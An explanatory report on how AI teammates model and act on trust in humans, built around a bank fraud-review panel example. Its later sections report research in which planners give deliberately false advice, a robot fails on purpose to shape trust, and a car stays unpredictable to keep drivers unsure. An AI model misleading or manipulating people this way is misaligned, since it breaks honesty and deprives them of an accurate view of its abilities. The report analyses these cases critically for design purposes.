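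Afterwards, 50 of the participants picked their goals from a list. Thirty-nine wanted to collect as many products as possible, and 34 wanted to do it as fast as possible. About half went for products that were easy because they were close or had an icon the participant recognised, and only two set out specifically to help X. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that people's strategy and how they weighed effort against reward influenced their trustworthiness more than the three traits did.

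The experiment doesn't establish this, though it is plausible, because the researchers did not measure strategies during the game or test whether strategies predicted success better than the traits did. Points alone can't explain people's choices. A lie earned as many personal points as a delivery and took far less work, so anyone who cared only about their personal score should have lied constantly. Sixteen people said they wanted to maximise that score, yet lies were rare. People's choices seem to have also reflected some reluctance to lie, at least while someone might be watching.

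### When people want their preferences to count

After the supermarket experiment, Centeio Jorge based an AI's decisions on a person's competence and willingness for each task instead of their ability, benevolence and integrity. Willingness depends on the effort, time or discomfort a task involves and on what the person gets out of it. The dissertation also suggests asking people directly how competent and willing they are, since both are hard to infer from behaviour. On the panel, for example, Omar could tell the AI that he is too busy for second looks after four o'clock.

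Another experiment in the dissertation tested a robot that takes such answers into account. In a simulated search and rescue mission, 72 people each worked with a virtual robot to carry victims to safety. Some victims were in water, where the player's avatar slowed down and a safety sensor beeped. The instructions told people to imagine they disliked going into the water. After a practice round, they rated their willingness to rescue victims in water at 3.75 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.78 on dry ground. They then did one mission with a robot that divided the areas according to their ratings and another with a robot that used the same division for everyone.

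Participants who could change the plan made an average of 0.37 changes when it reflected their ratings and 1.20 when it did not. Among the 64 people whose willingness varied between tasks, 56% said they would be more likely to work again with the robot that considered their willingness, and 25% chose the other robot. But their trust in the two robots did not differ significantly. Teams finished about 19 seconds faster when people could change the plan, so being able to change it may have helped regardless of which robot made it.

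Most participants thought a robot should prioritize achieving all the goals, then speed, then their own willingness. When the researchers asked what might change this order, 21 people said their willingness should count for less in more important tasks, and eight said the same about urgent ones. One person thought it should count for more when the stakes were high. Participants rated their willingness as more important over a year of missions than in a single mission (4.1 versus 3.4 on a seven-point scale).

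Centeio Jorge concludes that people want artificial teammates to consider their preferences only in non-critical situations, and that efficiency matters most to them in urgent or high-stakes work. The evidence for the second conclusion is better, because every mission was a rescue and nobody worked with these robots on a routine job. The dislike of water also came partly from an instruction. The results suggest that the panel's AI could let Ruth and Omar choose their second looks on a quiet afternoon, but should not use preference to decide who checks a transfer of four million pounds.

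### Updating the estimate

*How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that updates its beliefs about a person's competence and willingness during a rescue game. Both beliefs start at 0 for each type of task. When the AI observes something relevant, it raises or lowers them by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on how important the task is and how much it requires teammates to rely on each other. For example, a false report about the location of a badly injured victim lowers both beliefs by 0.4. The AI also adjusts its belief about willingness, assuming that people prefer easier tasks. Trust is the sum of the two beliefs, kept between −1 and 1.

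The rule is simple, but it quickly loses information. If each success adds 0.2 to both beliefs, trust reaches its maximum after three successes, and further successes don't change it. Adding the beliefs together is also questionable. An expert who refuses to help could have 0.5 for competence and −0.5 for willingness, which add up to 0, the same as for a stranger. And if the false report was a deliberate lie, it is poor evidence that the person can't find victims. The researchers built the model to study how an AI should communicate its trust, so it didn't need to measure people accurately.

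Other models focus on competence, comparing a person's estimated abilities with a task's demands. Centeio Jorge describes two, by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021) and Ali and colleagues (2022), that match people and robots to tasks to get the best expected performance. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also introduced the term "artificial trust".

A much simpler model for the panel shows how results can update this kind of estimate. Suppose Omar's ability with invoices is low, medium or high, and the AI initially treats the three levels as equally likely. Medium invoices require at least medium ability, and hard invoices require high ability. Omar is right 90% of the time when he has the required ability, and 50% of the time when he doesn't and has to guess. The AI's trust in him for a hard invoice is therefore (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.63.

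After each result, the AI updates the probability of each ability level using Bayes' rule:

new probability = old probability × chance of this result at that level / overall chance of this result

If Omar gets a hard invoice right, the probability that his ability is high rises from 1/3 to (1/3 × 0.9)/0.63, or 47%. The table shows the AI's trust in him at the start and after each possible first result.

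| First result | Trust for a medium invoice | Trust for a hard invoice |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Right on a medium invoice | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Wrong on a medium invoice | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Right on a hard invoice | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Wrong on a hard invoice | 0.72 | 0.54 |

A mistake on a medium invoice lowers trust for the next medium one from 0.77 to 0.61, while a mistake on a hard invoice lowers it only to 0.72. The Beta model described earlier would treat the two mistakes the same. Accounting for difficulty would help avoid unfairly marking Ruth down because she gets most of the hard payments.

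To judge Omar with such a model, the bank first has to know how hard each invoice is. It could estimate this from how often reviewers get each type of invoice right. But with only two reviewers, the same few answers would determine both how hard the invoices seem and how good the reviewers seem, so the bank would do better to also use results from other panels.

Models like this leave out a person's willingness. Centeio Jorge thinks this is probably acceptable in high-stakes work but riskier in long collaborations, where ignoring people's preferences could tire them out.

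### Language models as judges of people

An AI teammate built on a language model may skip these calculations. If the bank gives it a short description of Omar and asks how far to trust him, it will probably produce a number, and the bank won't know what the number depends on.

One way to find out what an AI's trust in a person depends on is to change one detail of the person's description at a time. Suppose the AI's trust score falls from 80 to 50 when the description changes from "skilled" to "unskilled", and from 80 to 77 when only the person's age changes. Skill then has a weight of 30 points and age a weight of 3. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Lerman and Dover estimated such weights for competence, benevolence, integrity and demographic details. They ran 43,200 simulations across five scenarios.

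In most cases, the three traits strongly predicted how much a model trusted someone, as they do in human judgments. Age, religion and gender also affected trust in some cases, especially in scenarios involving money. This is a warning for a bank, although its own model may have different biases because the tested models date from 2025 or earlier. The Gemini versions also varied between scenarios, which makes it harder to tell whether a difference came from the scenario or the model.

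A later version of the study, published in Proceedings of the Royal Society A, includes about 1,000 human participants for comparison. According to the Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People*, the models reproduce the structure of human judgment but apply it more rigidly, and their biases may be harder to detect. Some rigidity could help on the panel, because Ruth and Omar should be held to the same standard. But a consistent bias against older people would affect every older reviewer, while the biases of several human managers might partly cancel out.

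A language model may also have expectations about people before it knows anything about them. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measured these using the Trust Game, in which one player can send money to another, the money grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending more is riskier, so the amount indicates how trustworthy the first player expects the second to be. GPT-4.1's expectations closely matched those of people. But a model that expects a typical stranger to return a fair share may still badly misjudge how well a typical reviewer spots forged invoices.

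The bank can count Omar's correct answers, so it doesn't need a language model to guess how accurate he is. A language model could still be useful for summarising the reasons he gives.

### A fair record of a reviewer

Most researchers in this field have no correct answer to check their estimates against. Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2023) therefore suggest comparing the results of an AI's decisions with those of simple alternatives, such as an AI that always trusts people, one that never does, and one that decides at random. The bank can make the same comparison and also check its estimates against the results of its investigations.

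The bank already stores answers and outcomes for each type of payment. It should also record how hard each payment was, how many the reviewer had that day, and whether the file was complete, because a mistake made from an incomplete file is weak evidence of poor judgment. An estimate of accuracy shouldn't include the reviewer's speed, friendliness, or rate of agreement with the AI.

An AI's record of a reviewer's decisions should separate missed frauds from false alarms, because overall accuracy can rank a useless reviewer above a useful one. Suppose 10% of payments are fraudulent. A reviewer who never flags a payment is right 90% of the time but catches no fraud. Another reviewer catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 10% of the honest payments, so their overall accuracy is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 89%.

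A few results are weak evidence of a new reviewer's accuracy. The AI in the rescue game deals with short records by keeping a confidence value for its beliefs. Confidence rises when the AI sees consistent behaviour, and the AI relies on someone for a task only if both trust and confidence are high enough. This would work less well on the panel, because someone who is right 70% of the time will keep producing mixed results, and confidence might stay low even after hundreds of payments. Basing confidence on the number of results would be better.

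The bank can also start newcomers at the average for other reviewers. If that average is 80% on invoices, the AI could treat a newcomer as if they had already judged 20 invoices and got 16 right. If the newcomer then got three of their first five right, the estimate would be 19/25, or 76%, instead of 60%. If they got 60 of their first 100 right, the estimate would be 76/120, or 63%, because their own results would count for much more than the starting point. The number 20 is only an example, and the bank should use a smaller one if reviewers differ widely in ability, so that each person's own results outweigh the starting average sooner.

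Willingness matters less for the panel's votes than for second looks, because every member has to vote on every payment, but it can still affect how carefully they vote. Suppose Omar is right on 90% of the invoices he reads properly and 50% of those he clicks through, and he reads 80% of them properly. His overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. That figure is enough to predict how likely his next vote is to be right if nothing changes, but it would soon be out of date if the bank halved his workload and he started reading every invoice properly. The bank also can't tell from it whether he needs training or more time.

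If the bank let reviewers skip payments, willingness would matter again. A reviewer who skipped the difficult payments could build a better record than an equally good colleague who reviewed every payment.

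## How an AI teammate acts on trust

An AI with good records of Ruth and Omar still has to decide how to use those records. Suppose it rates an invoice as forged, and Ruth has just called the invoice genuine. Its next step should depend partly on how much Ruth trusts it, which helps predict what she will do with its answer, and partly on how much it trusts her. If she is usually right about invoices, the AI should give her answer a lot of weight, even if she ignores the AI's. If she is often wrong but trusts the AI, a short warning may be enough.

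| What the AI can do | Why Ruth's trust in the AI matters | Why the AI's trust in Ruth matters |
|---|---|---|
| Advise her | She may need more evidence if her trust is low, and a warning about possible errors if it is high | Advice helps most on payments she tends to get wrong |
| Ask her | She may ignore questions from a system she thinks is useless | Her answer has to be good enough to change the AI's |
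| Defer to her | She may take deference as a sign that the AI is incompetent | Deferring helps only if she is more likely to be right |
| Offer help | She may refuse it | A low estimate for a task is a reason to offer |
| Take or hand over a task | She may take the task back | She has to be able and willing to do what it hands over |

### When to ask

Suppose the AI is 70% sure that a payment is fraudulent and can ask Omar for his opinion. He is right about 90% of invoices, whether fraudulent or genuine, and his mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the payment is an invoice and he calls it genuine, the chance of fraud falls to 0.07/0.34, or 21%, so the AI should change its answer. Asking him raises the AI's accuracy on such invoices from 70% to 90%.

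Omar is right on only 65% of card payments. If he calls a card payment genuine, the chance of fraud is still 0.245/0.44, or 56%. The AI would answer yes whatever he said, so asking him would waste his time.

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, built a program that learns how reliable its adviser is. It assigns a probability to each of five levels of reliability, from random suggestions to nearly perfect ones, and updates these probabilities after every suggestion. In a simulated game of tag, a program without advice scored −10.7 on average, where scores closer to zero are better. With a poor adviser, a program that followed every suggestion scored −13.7, while the one that learned scored −8.0, which was better than having no advice. With a good adviser, the two programs scored −3.3 and −2.8, respectively.

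The program can also allow for an adviser whose reliability changes, as Omar's might towards the end of a shift. In another version, it has to request advice, and each request loses the program points or uses up a fixed allowance, which discourages excessive requests. The tag results all came from simulated advisers who made mistakes in the way the program assumed, so real people's reliability may be harder to estimate.

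### Planning around hidden trust

An AI that works with someone repeatedly can also change how much they trust it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built this into a robot's planning in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their model, the trust-POMDP, treats the person's trust as the hidden variable in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when something important can't be observed directly.

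In one task, a person and a robot arm clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and picks up the object. The team earns 1 point when the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass, but none if it drops a bottle. The team gets no points for an object if the person steps in.

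The robot plans as follows:

1. It starts with a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7.
2. It reaches for an object and sees whether the person steps in, which is more likely when trust is low.
3. It updates the probabilities, allowing for the result as well, since success tends to raise trust and failure to lower it.
4. It chooses the next object by comparing the points it can expect over the rest of the task, including any it will gain later because the person trusts it more.

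Trust matters most for the glass, where letting the robot continue earns 3 points if it succeeds and loses 9 if it fails. Someone who thinks it will succeed with probability b expects v = 3b − 9(1 − b) points from letting it continue, which is positive only if b is above 0.75. In the model, their chance of letting it continue is 1/(1 + e^−v), which rises from 14% at b = 0.6 (v = −1.8) to 86% at b = 0.9 (v = 1.8).

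Suppose handling three bottles successfully would raise b from 0.6 to 0.9, and the robot never drops anything. Reaching for the glass first earns about 0.4 points on average (0.14 × 3), while reaching for it after the bottles earns about 2.6. A robot that ignores trust reaches for the glass first because the glass is worth the most.

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who did the task online with videos of the robot. The version with trust explained people's choices only slightly better than the one without it, despite having more parameters. They then compared the two robots in experiments with 201 new people online and 20 in person. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than with the other robot. In person, they stepped in 71% less often for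 the glass and never for the can. Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the robots. The trust-POMDP robot seems to have done better because it tried to move the glass once people trusted it enough, rather than because they trusted it more overall. Both robots always succeeded, so stepping in was always a mistake, and the experiments can't show how well the method works when people are right to step in.

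Chen and colleagues explored that case only in simulation. They made the robot break the glass in 90% of its attempts, so each attempt would lose 7.8 points on average. They also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3 points. The robot then reached for the can first, to test how far the person trusted it. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. This policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one designed to maximize trust.

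The simulation shows that maximising trust can make a team perform worse. It is less persuasive as an argument for having an AI fail on purpose, because Chen and colleagues point out that their robot arm could not talk, whereas the panel's AI can tell Ruth that it is bad at a certain type of invoice.

Later researchers have kept the idea of planning around hidden trust but changed the other parts of the model. For example, the delivery-robot model of Mangalindan and colleagues, described earlier, tracks only two levels of trust. Other work has looked at robots that give advice, which people can reject in more than one way.

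### When the planner misleads people

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a serious flaw in this kind of planning. In their simulations, a robot scouts 15 sites for threats and recommends whether its human partner should wear heavy protective gear. The gear takes time to put on, but going in without it risks injury. Trust follows the Beta model, and each failure counts twice as much as a success. The planner must also assume how people act when they distrust it. They might ignore its advice and use their own judgment, or do the opposite of what it recommends.

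If the planner assumes that people do the opposite of advice they don't trust, it learns to recommend the option it calculates to be worse. Suppose the robot estimates a 6% chance of a threat. Using the paper's values, going in without gear carries an average penalty of about 12, and wearing it carries a penalty of about 51. A person whose trust is 0.2 does the opposite of the advice 80% of the time. Honest advice not to wear the gear has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 51, or about 43. False advice to wear it has a lower expected penalty of 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 51, or about 20.

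False advice also tends to lower trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite next time. The planner's reward depends only on time and injuries, so someone who reliably does the opposite of its advice is as useful to it as someone who reliably follows it. If trust is close to 0.5, the planner even tends to lower it, because a failure changes trust more than a success does.

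When the planner assumed that people would ignore advice they distrusted, it did not mislead them. It had better information than they did, so it needed their trust to get them to use that information.

Guo and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a trust-seeking reward, which gives the robot bonus points when its recommendation proves right. The bonus starts at about 30 points and falls almost to zero by the last site. With this bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, but it could still mislead people at the last site, where it had no future trust to gain.

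The table shows average scores over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot. In every row, the planner assumes that distrustful people do the opposite. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | What people really do when they distrust the robot | No trust bonus | With trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Do the opposite | −798 | −801 |
| 0.67 | Use their own judgment | −716 | −698 |
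| 0.33 | Do the opposite | −768 | −833 |
| 0.33 | Use their own judgment | −809 | −763 |

The bonus lowers the score most when people start with low trust and do the opposite of what the robot advises, because false advice would otherwise have worked. If they use their own judgment instead, the bonus raises the score, because false advice only drives them away from a robot that could help them. The bonus makes little difference when people start with high trust and do the opposite of advice they distrust. These results all come from simulations. People do sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but the study did not test whether they respond to robots this way.

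A later paper put a limit on how much performance a trust bonus can cost. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, assign a value to each state of trust and make the bonus equal to the change in that value. If the value goes from 2 to 5 to 4, the bonuses are +3 and −1. They add up to 2, which is just the final value minus the starting value. Limiting the range of possible final values therefore limits how far the bonus can pull the robot away from its task. (The full version also discounts later steps.)

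In simulation, the robot misled people in fewer situations as the designer allowed a larger loss, but the allowed loss had to be large before the robot was honest in most situations. The same method could reward the robot for moving people's trust towards a chosen level instead of always raising it. That would suit calibration better, but the paper's simulations did not include this.

Both papers score honesty alongside other goals, so the AI can trade it off against them. The bank could avoid this by requiring the AI to always report its real answer and letting it plan only how to explain that answer.

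### Adapting the explanation to trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this kind of adaptation with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 questions, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected what they did when they disagreed with it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

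The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test on the science questions with a real language model, this raised accuracy at those levels of trust from 58.4% to 67.8%. People with low trust rejected fewer correct answers (44.4% instead of 65.1%), and people with high trust accepted fewer wrong ones (42.4% instead of 56.4%). Giving the same kind of explanation every time helped less and sometimes made people less accurate. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance.

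The method requires people to rate their trust after every question. The researchers tried to predict these ratings from the record of answers instead, but their best predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the real ones. High trust is also sometimes justified. If the AI is right much more often than Ruth, giving her reasons to doubt it could make her less accurate.

An AI can also help people calibrate their trust without estimating how much they trust it. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Predictions*, a study of income predictions, that people calibrated their trust better when the AI conveyed its strengths and weaknesses. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), the AI also estimated how likely the person was to be right, and presented its advice according to which of them was more likely to be right. The study's three designs led to better decisions than people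 (72% correct) or the AI (70%) made alone. People shown only the AI's confidence were also right 72% of the time.

### Switching between agreement and correction

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, adapt the AI's answer itself. An AI can help most where people are weak, but people may lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need it. In the paper's model, people keep their own answer when they are sure. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases they are sure about. If the AI disagrees with Ruth on 30% of the cases she is sure about, she has a 70% chance of following it when she is unsure.

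Suppose Ruth is right on 60% of the payments she is unsure about, and the AI is right on 80% of them. If she follows the AI 70% of the time, she gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60%, or 74%, of them right. If the AI always agreed with her when she was sure, she would follow it every time she was unsure and get 80% of those payments right.

Training one model both to agree with people and to correct them is hard, so a method published in February 2026 uses two. One learns to reproduce people's answers in cases where they are confident, and the other learns to give correct answers in cases where they are not. For each case, the person sees the answer from whichever model is more confident, so choosing between the models doesn't require measuring the person's confidence.

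Amin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. People alone were right 65.1% of the time. Accuracy was 69.1% with a standard AI, 70.9% with a single AI trained to improve the team's decisions, and 75.1% with the switching method. The paper's headline gains of 9% and 6% over the first two AIs are relative, and equal about 6 and 4 percentage points.

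The researchers simulated the team's decisions from data on people's accuracy and confidence instead of testing live users, and the simulation used the same model of trust that the method relies on. If agreement builds less trust than the model assumes, the gains could be smaller. The switching AI was right 82.6% of the time by itself, compared with 69.9% for the standard AI, so some of the improvement may come from better answers. The team was less accurate than the switching AI alone, so it did not achieve complementarity.

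The method would be risky on a voting panel, where the AI's answer counts as a vote. In the simulation, people who are sure ignore the AI, so its agreement cannot change their decisions. But if Ruth is sure on a panel that a forged invoice is genuine and the AI has learned to agree with her, together they will outvote Omar, even if he spotted the forgery. The AI's agreement may also raise her trust in it, even though it only copied her answer.

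### Sharing out tasks

*Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that uses its trust in people to decide who does what. It estimates whether a teammate can and will do each task, divides the work, explains its plan and lets the person change it. It then uses the results and the person's changes to update its estimates.

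Suppose a suspicious invoice requires a call to the supplier and a search of past payments, and Ruth has time for only one. She has a 90% chance of handling the call well and an 80% chance of doing the search well. The AI's chances are 50% and 75%. Ruth is better at both, but she should make the call and leave the search to the AI. The chance that both go well is then 0.90 × 0.75, or about 68%, compared with 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, if they swap tasks. An AI that gave each task to whoever it trusted more would give Ruth both, and she doesn't have time for both.

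The explanation should include these reasons, so that Ruth doesn't conclude that the AI thinks she is bad at searches. She also needs to be able to change the plan, because she may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the supplier's office is closed.

The AI needs a goal as well as estimates. The fastest plan may not be the safest or the one Ruth likes best, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues note that such goals can conflict. They proposed a study in which the AI would take the tasks its partner least wanted, with or without explaining the plan in advance. The paper reports no results, but the rescue experiment with 72 people described earlier tested a similar idea.

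### Earning trust or manipulating it

Calibrated trust is a good goal, but it doesn't justify every way of reaching it. The bank should ask whether what the AI shows people is true, and whether it brings their trust closer to matching what the AI can do.

| What the AI does | Is it truthful? | Does trust become better calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| States its strengths and weaknesses | Yes, if its records are accurate | Probably |
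| Starts with easy tasks when it is also good at hard ones | Yes | Yes, if trust was too low |
| Starts with easy tasks when it is bad at hard ones | Yes, but it leaves out something important | No |
| Fails on purpose before a task it is bad at | No | Yes, for that task |
| Gives false advice to people who do the opposite | No | No, if it is usually right |

Starting with easy tasks can therefore be fair or misleading. A run of correct answers on card payments may persuade Ruth to give the AI a chance with invoices, which is fair if it is good at them but could lead her to overtrust it if it is not. Deliberate failures cause a different problem, because Ruth can't learn from the AI's mistakes if some are staged.

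Another useful test is whether a method would still work if people knew about it. Ruth could know that the AI gives her counterarguments when her trust is high and still find them useful, but false advice would stop working once she knew it was false. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people that an AI is modelling their trust. But they also tried showing people with low trust a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't improve people's decisions, and it would be hard to defend even if it had.

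An AI has more to gain from manipulating a person when their goals differ. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studies a self-driving car that repeatedly tries to merge in front of the same driver. Drivers learn to block a car that predictably gives way, so one version of the car acts unpredictably to make them cautious. Another version alternates between giving way predictably and acting unpredictably. It switches to acting unpredictably when too few of its recent merges have succeeded or when the driver seems to expect it to yield.

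Thirty people drove against each version 20 times in a simulator. Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the predictable car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. The switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one, but partly by keeping them unsure of what it would do. Calibrated trust requires people to know what to expect, and an AI that shares Ruth's goal has no good reason to keep her unsure.

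*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that an AI can also use a model of a group's trust to mislead the group. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping the AI's estimates of Ruth's and Omar's trust away from the part of the AI that decides how to vote. Those estimates could still affect how the AI explains its answer, but should never affect the answer itself.

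## Turning trust into voting weights

The bank also has to decide how much each vote should count. It could count all three equally or use weighted majority voting, which gives each member a weight and picks the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight. Depending on the weights, this can make the panel more or less accurate than a simple majority.

Suppose the panel now reviews large transfers that an automatic filter has marked as suspicious, and half of them turn out to be fraudulent. Ruth is right on 70% of these transfers, Omar on 65% and the AI on 80%. Each is equally accurate on fraudulent and honest transfers, and their mistakes are unrelated. (Members of real panels often make the same mistakes, which changes the results considerably.)

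### Where the log-odds weight comes from

Ruth answers yes to 70% of the fraudulent transfers and 30% of the honest ones, so her yes is 2.33 times (0.70/0.30) as likely when a transfer is fraudulent as when it is honest. By Bayes' rule, her yes multiplies the odds of fraud by 2.33, and her no divides them by the same number. The same calculation gives 1.86 (0.65/0.35) for Omar and 4 (0.80/0.20) for the AI.

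The odds of fraud start at 1, because half the transfers are fraudulent. If Ruth and Omar answer yes and the AI answers no, the odds become 2.33 × 1.86 / 4, or 1.08. That is a 52% chance of fraud, so the best verdict is yes.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and so into a vote. A member who is right with probability p gets this weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Ruth's weight is 0.85, Omar's is 0.62 and the AI's is 1.39. In the example, Ruth and Omar's yes votes total 1.47 against the AI's 1.39 for no, so yes wins again. Only the relative sizes matter, since doubling every weight would leave every verdict the same.

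A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Anyone who does worse gets a negative weight, so the panel would count their yes as evidence for no. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, recommend ignoring such members instead. A malicious member who knew that the panel reversed their votes could answer correctly to push it towards a wrong verdict.

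The mathematical study of majority voting goes back to Condorcet in 1785. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with the log-odds rule. But *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving that weighted majority rules are optimal, and Shapley and Grofman (1984) with establishing the log-odds formula for the weights. "Optimal" means that no other way of combining the votes is right more often, provided that the members' accuracies are known and their mistakes are independent.

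The rule also covers panels made up only of AI systems. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves it for groups of language models and points out that equally accurate members should have equal votes. Someone who asks the same model a question several times can therefore just take the most common answer.

### Rare frauds and costly mistakes

The panel's transfers are a simple case because half are fraudulent and all mistakes count the same. *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026) shows that a simple majority is generally not the best rule when the possible answers are not equally likely, when some members are more reliable than others or make one kind of error more often than another, or when some mistakes are worse than others.

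If only 10% of the transfers were fraudulent, the odds of fraud would start at 1/9, and ln(1/9) is −2.20. This works like a fourth member who always votes no with a weight of 2.20. Ruth, Omar and the AI have a total weight of 2.85, so the verdict would be yes only if all three voted yes.

If a missed fraud cost the bank nine times as much as a false alarm, this difference would add ln 9, or 2.20, to the yes side. That would cancel the effect of fraud being rare, and the ordinary weights would apply again.

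A member may also need one weight for yes and another for no. For example, a reviewer who catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 10% of honest payments has a yes weight of ln(0.80/0.10), or 2.08, and a no weight of ln(0.90/0.20), or 1.50. Their yes is stronger evidence than their no because they rarely raise false alarms.

Berend and Kontorovich note that the share of each answer is easy to estimate from data, and they consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption. For a bank, the cost of each mistake may be harder to settle than the share of frauds, because someone has to put a price on blocking an honest customer.

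### When weights change the verdict

On a panel of three, any two members outvote the third unless the third has more weight than both of them together. Weights therefore either reproduce a simple majority or let one member decide every case.

With the AI at 80%, Ruth and Omar together outweigh it by 1.47 to 1.39, so weighted voting gives the same result as a simple majority. Ruth and Omar are both right on 0.70 × 0.65, or 45.5%, of transfers. They disagree on 44%, where the AI's vote decides the outcome and is right 80% of the time. The panel's accuracy is therefore 45.5% + 0.44 × 80%, or 80.7%. The panel achieves complementarity, but its gain over the AI alone is less than one percentage point.

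If the AI is right on 90% of transfers, its weight is 2.20 and its vote decides the verdict, however Ruth and Omar vote. The panel is then right 90% of the time, compared with 85.1% under a simple majority.

| AI's accuracy | AI's weight | Simple majority | AI alone | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 76.3% | 70% | 76.3% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 78.5% | 75% | 78.5% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80.7% | 80% | 80.7% |
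| 85% | 1.73 | 82.9% | 85% | 85% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 85.1% | 90% | 90% |

An AI has to be more than 81.25% reliable to be worth following when Ruth and Omar both disagree with it. When the two of them agree, their combined factor is 2.33 × 1.86, or 4.33, and odds of 4.33 to 1 equal a probability of 81.25%. This threshold depends on how accurate the people are. If training raised Omar's accuracy from 65% to 75%, the AI would need to be more than 87.5% reliable to decide every case.

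Weights can help more on larger panels. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses a panel with two strong members and three weaker ones. If the strong members are right 90% of the time and the others 60%, following one strong member gives 90% accuracy and a simple majority gives 87.7%. Giving each strong member three times the weight of a weaker one raises accuracy to 92.7%, because the panel then follows the strong members when they agree and lets the weaker ones break the tie when they don't.

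### Tested records and felt trust

*Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who weight experts by how competent the experts seem, and notes that the log-odds rule is optimal when it uses their true competence. The rule calculates each expert's weight from the probability that the expert is right. A trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be converted into that probability just by dividing 5 by 7.

Trust on a scale from 0 to 1 can be wrong too. In the Beta model, a reviewer who counts each failure three times would have trust of 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75, in an AI that is right 90% of the time. If the bank set the AI's weight from that reviewer's trust, the weight would be 1.10 instead of 2.20. The panel would then decide by simple majority and be right 85.1% of the time instead of 90%.

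Overtrust can do similar damage. Suppose Ruth has spent a month watching the AI do very well on card payments, and her trust in it is 0.90. The bank uses that figure as the AI's accuracy on transfers, where the AI is right only 70% of the time. The AI's vote would then decide every case and 70% of verdicts would be right, compared with 76.3% under a simple majority. The loss is 6.3 points, or 63 more wrong verdicts in every 1,000 transfers.

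Many errors in trust do no harm because they don't change any verdicts. For Ruth and Omar, any figure for the AI between about 56% and 81% gives the same verdicts as a simple majority vote. Bai and colleagues describe accuracy as a staircase because it stays level as trust moves away from the correct value, then drops suddenly when a verdict changes.

In their numerical examples, overestimating a member usually did more harm than underestimating one. They suggest this is because a member with a large weight sways many decisions, while one with a small weight matters only in close votes. The panel's losses of 6.3 and 4.9 points fit this pattern, but it doesn't always hold. If the bank underestimated the 90%-accurate AI at 55%, Ruth's vote would narrowly outweigh Omar's and the AI's combined, so she would decide every case and accuracy would fall by 20 points.

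The trust an AI reports in people may also differ from the weight it gives their answers. *Human aversion?* (2025) compared the trust that AI agents reported in other predictors with the weight they gave to those predictors' estimates. After errors, the agents gave less weight to human predictors, but they did the same to machine-learning predictors only when the error was extremely large. Their reported trust did not show this difference. A bank that asked such an agent how much it trusted Omar could get a reassuring number while the agent discounted his answers.

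The bank should therefore set weights from tested records, using the first answers that it already stores for each type of payment.

### How a short record can hand over control

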